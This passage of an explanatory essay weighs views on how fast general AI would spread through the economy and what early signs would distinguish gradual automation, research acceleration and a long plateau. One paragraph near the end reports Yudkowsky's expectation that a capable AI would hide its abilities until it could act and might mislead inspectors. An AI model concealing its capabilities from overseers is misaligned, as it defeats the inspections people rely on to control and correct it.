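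Narayanan and Kapoor's account also explains why abundant AI might not make everything abundant. When a machine takes over one part of a job, the remaining parts limit how much gets done. They expect people to spend more of their time specifying what AI should do, checking it and taking responsibility for it. A construction company with free designs would still need land, permits and inspections, and neighbours' lawsuits could still delay it.

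The slow spread of driverless taxis fits this account well. A fleet of AI-controlled cranes would also need regulators' approval, and one bad accident could shut it down, as happened to Cruise.

Binder replies that general AI would spread more like a wave of skilled workers than like cars or trains. Employers could instruct the AI as they would a new employee, so they would not need to learn a new technology. This is persuasive for remote work, but a robot crane operator would first have to be built and approved, whereas a skilled human operator already has a body and a licence.

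He also argues that regulation in one place would move the robots elsewhere. If one American state banned them, another would collect the profits, and a country that refused them would fall behind its rivals. The factories in Binder's model would also be mostly new, so someone building an automated machine-tool plant would have no existing layout to preserve, unlike the owners who had to redesign old factories for electricity.

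Binder is less convincing when he calls diffusion a rounding error. He reasons that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years hardly matter. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, which would matter as much as the date of AGI. Even five extra years would make a large difference to a government trying to write safety rules or prepare for unemployment.

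AI research is the clearest exception to slow diffusion so far. If METR is right, a leading company reorganised much of its research around AI within about a year. Its engineers could test the results quickly and needed nobody else's permission. This shows that slow adoption by the rest of the economy need not hold back the field where an intelligence explosion would begin, although construction may not change as fast.

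### What people would notice first

These arguments lead to three scenarios that would look different from the outside.

| Scenario | Early signs | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual automation | Growth rises well above 3% in many countries as robots and software take over more work | AI research becomes many times faster while growth stays near its trend |
| Research acceleration before robots | AI companies improve their models ever faster, while most factories and building sites look the same | Progress slows because experiments run short of chips or ideas |
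| Long plateau | AI improves at its old pace or slower, and firms spend decades adopting it | Robots learn most new jobs without site-by-site engineering, and orders multiply |

Gradual automation would give the most warning, because it would appear in ordinary economic statistics. It could also be too slow to meet Christiano's definition. RAND modelled 2025 to 2045 and compared narrow AI tools with general agents that can copy themselves. Adopting the agents could raise annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. Added to ordinary growth of 2% a year, that would double output in about 12 years.

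Research acceleration fits the evidence of December 2026 best, since METR found progress about twice as fast at a company whose models still cannot load a dishwasher. The first physical signs would probably be rising spending on chips and electricity. If AI then became able to run factories, Binder expects investors would outbid everyone else for machine tools and construction workers. Physical goods would become more expensive at first, and more people might take factory jobs, so the start of an industrial explosion could resemble earlier manufacturing booms.

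If Yudkowsky is right, there may be no such boom to notice. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to hide its abilities until it can act, so growth figures would stay normal until then. In that case, inspections inside AI companies would be much more useful than economic statistics, although an AI hiding its abilities could mislead the inspectors too.

A long plateau would be hard to recognise in its first years, because growth would look normal in that scenario too. The best early sign would again come from inside the companies. Cotra points out that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new, faster rate. If the help stopped increasing, a repeat of METR's study in late 2027 should show progress slowing towards its old rate.
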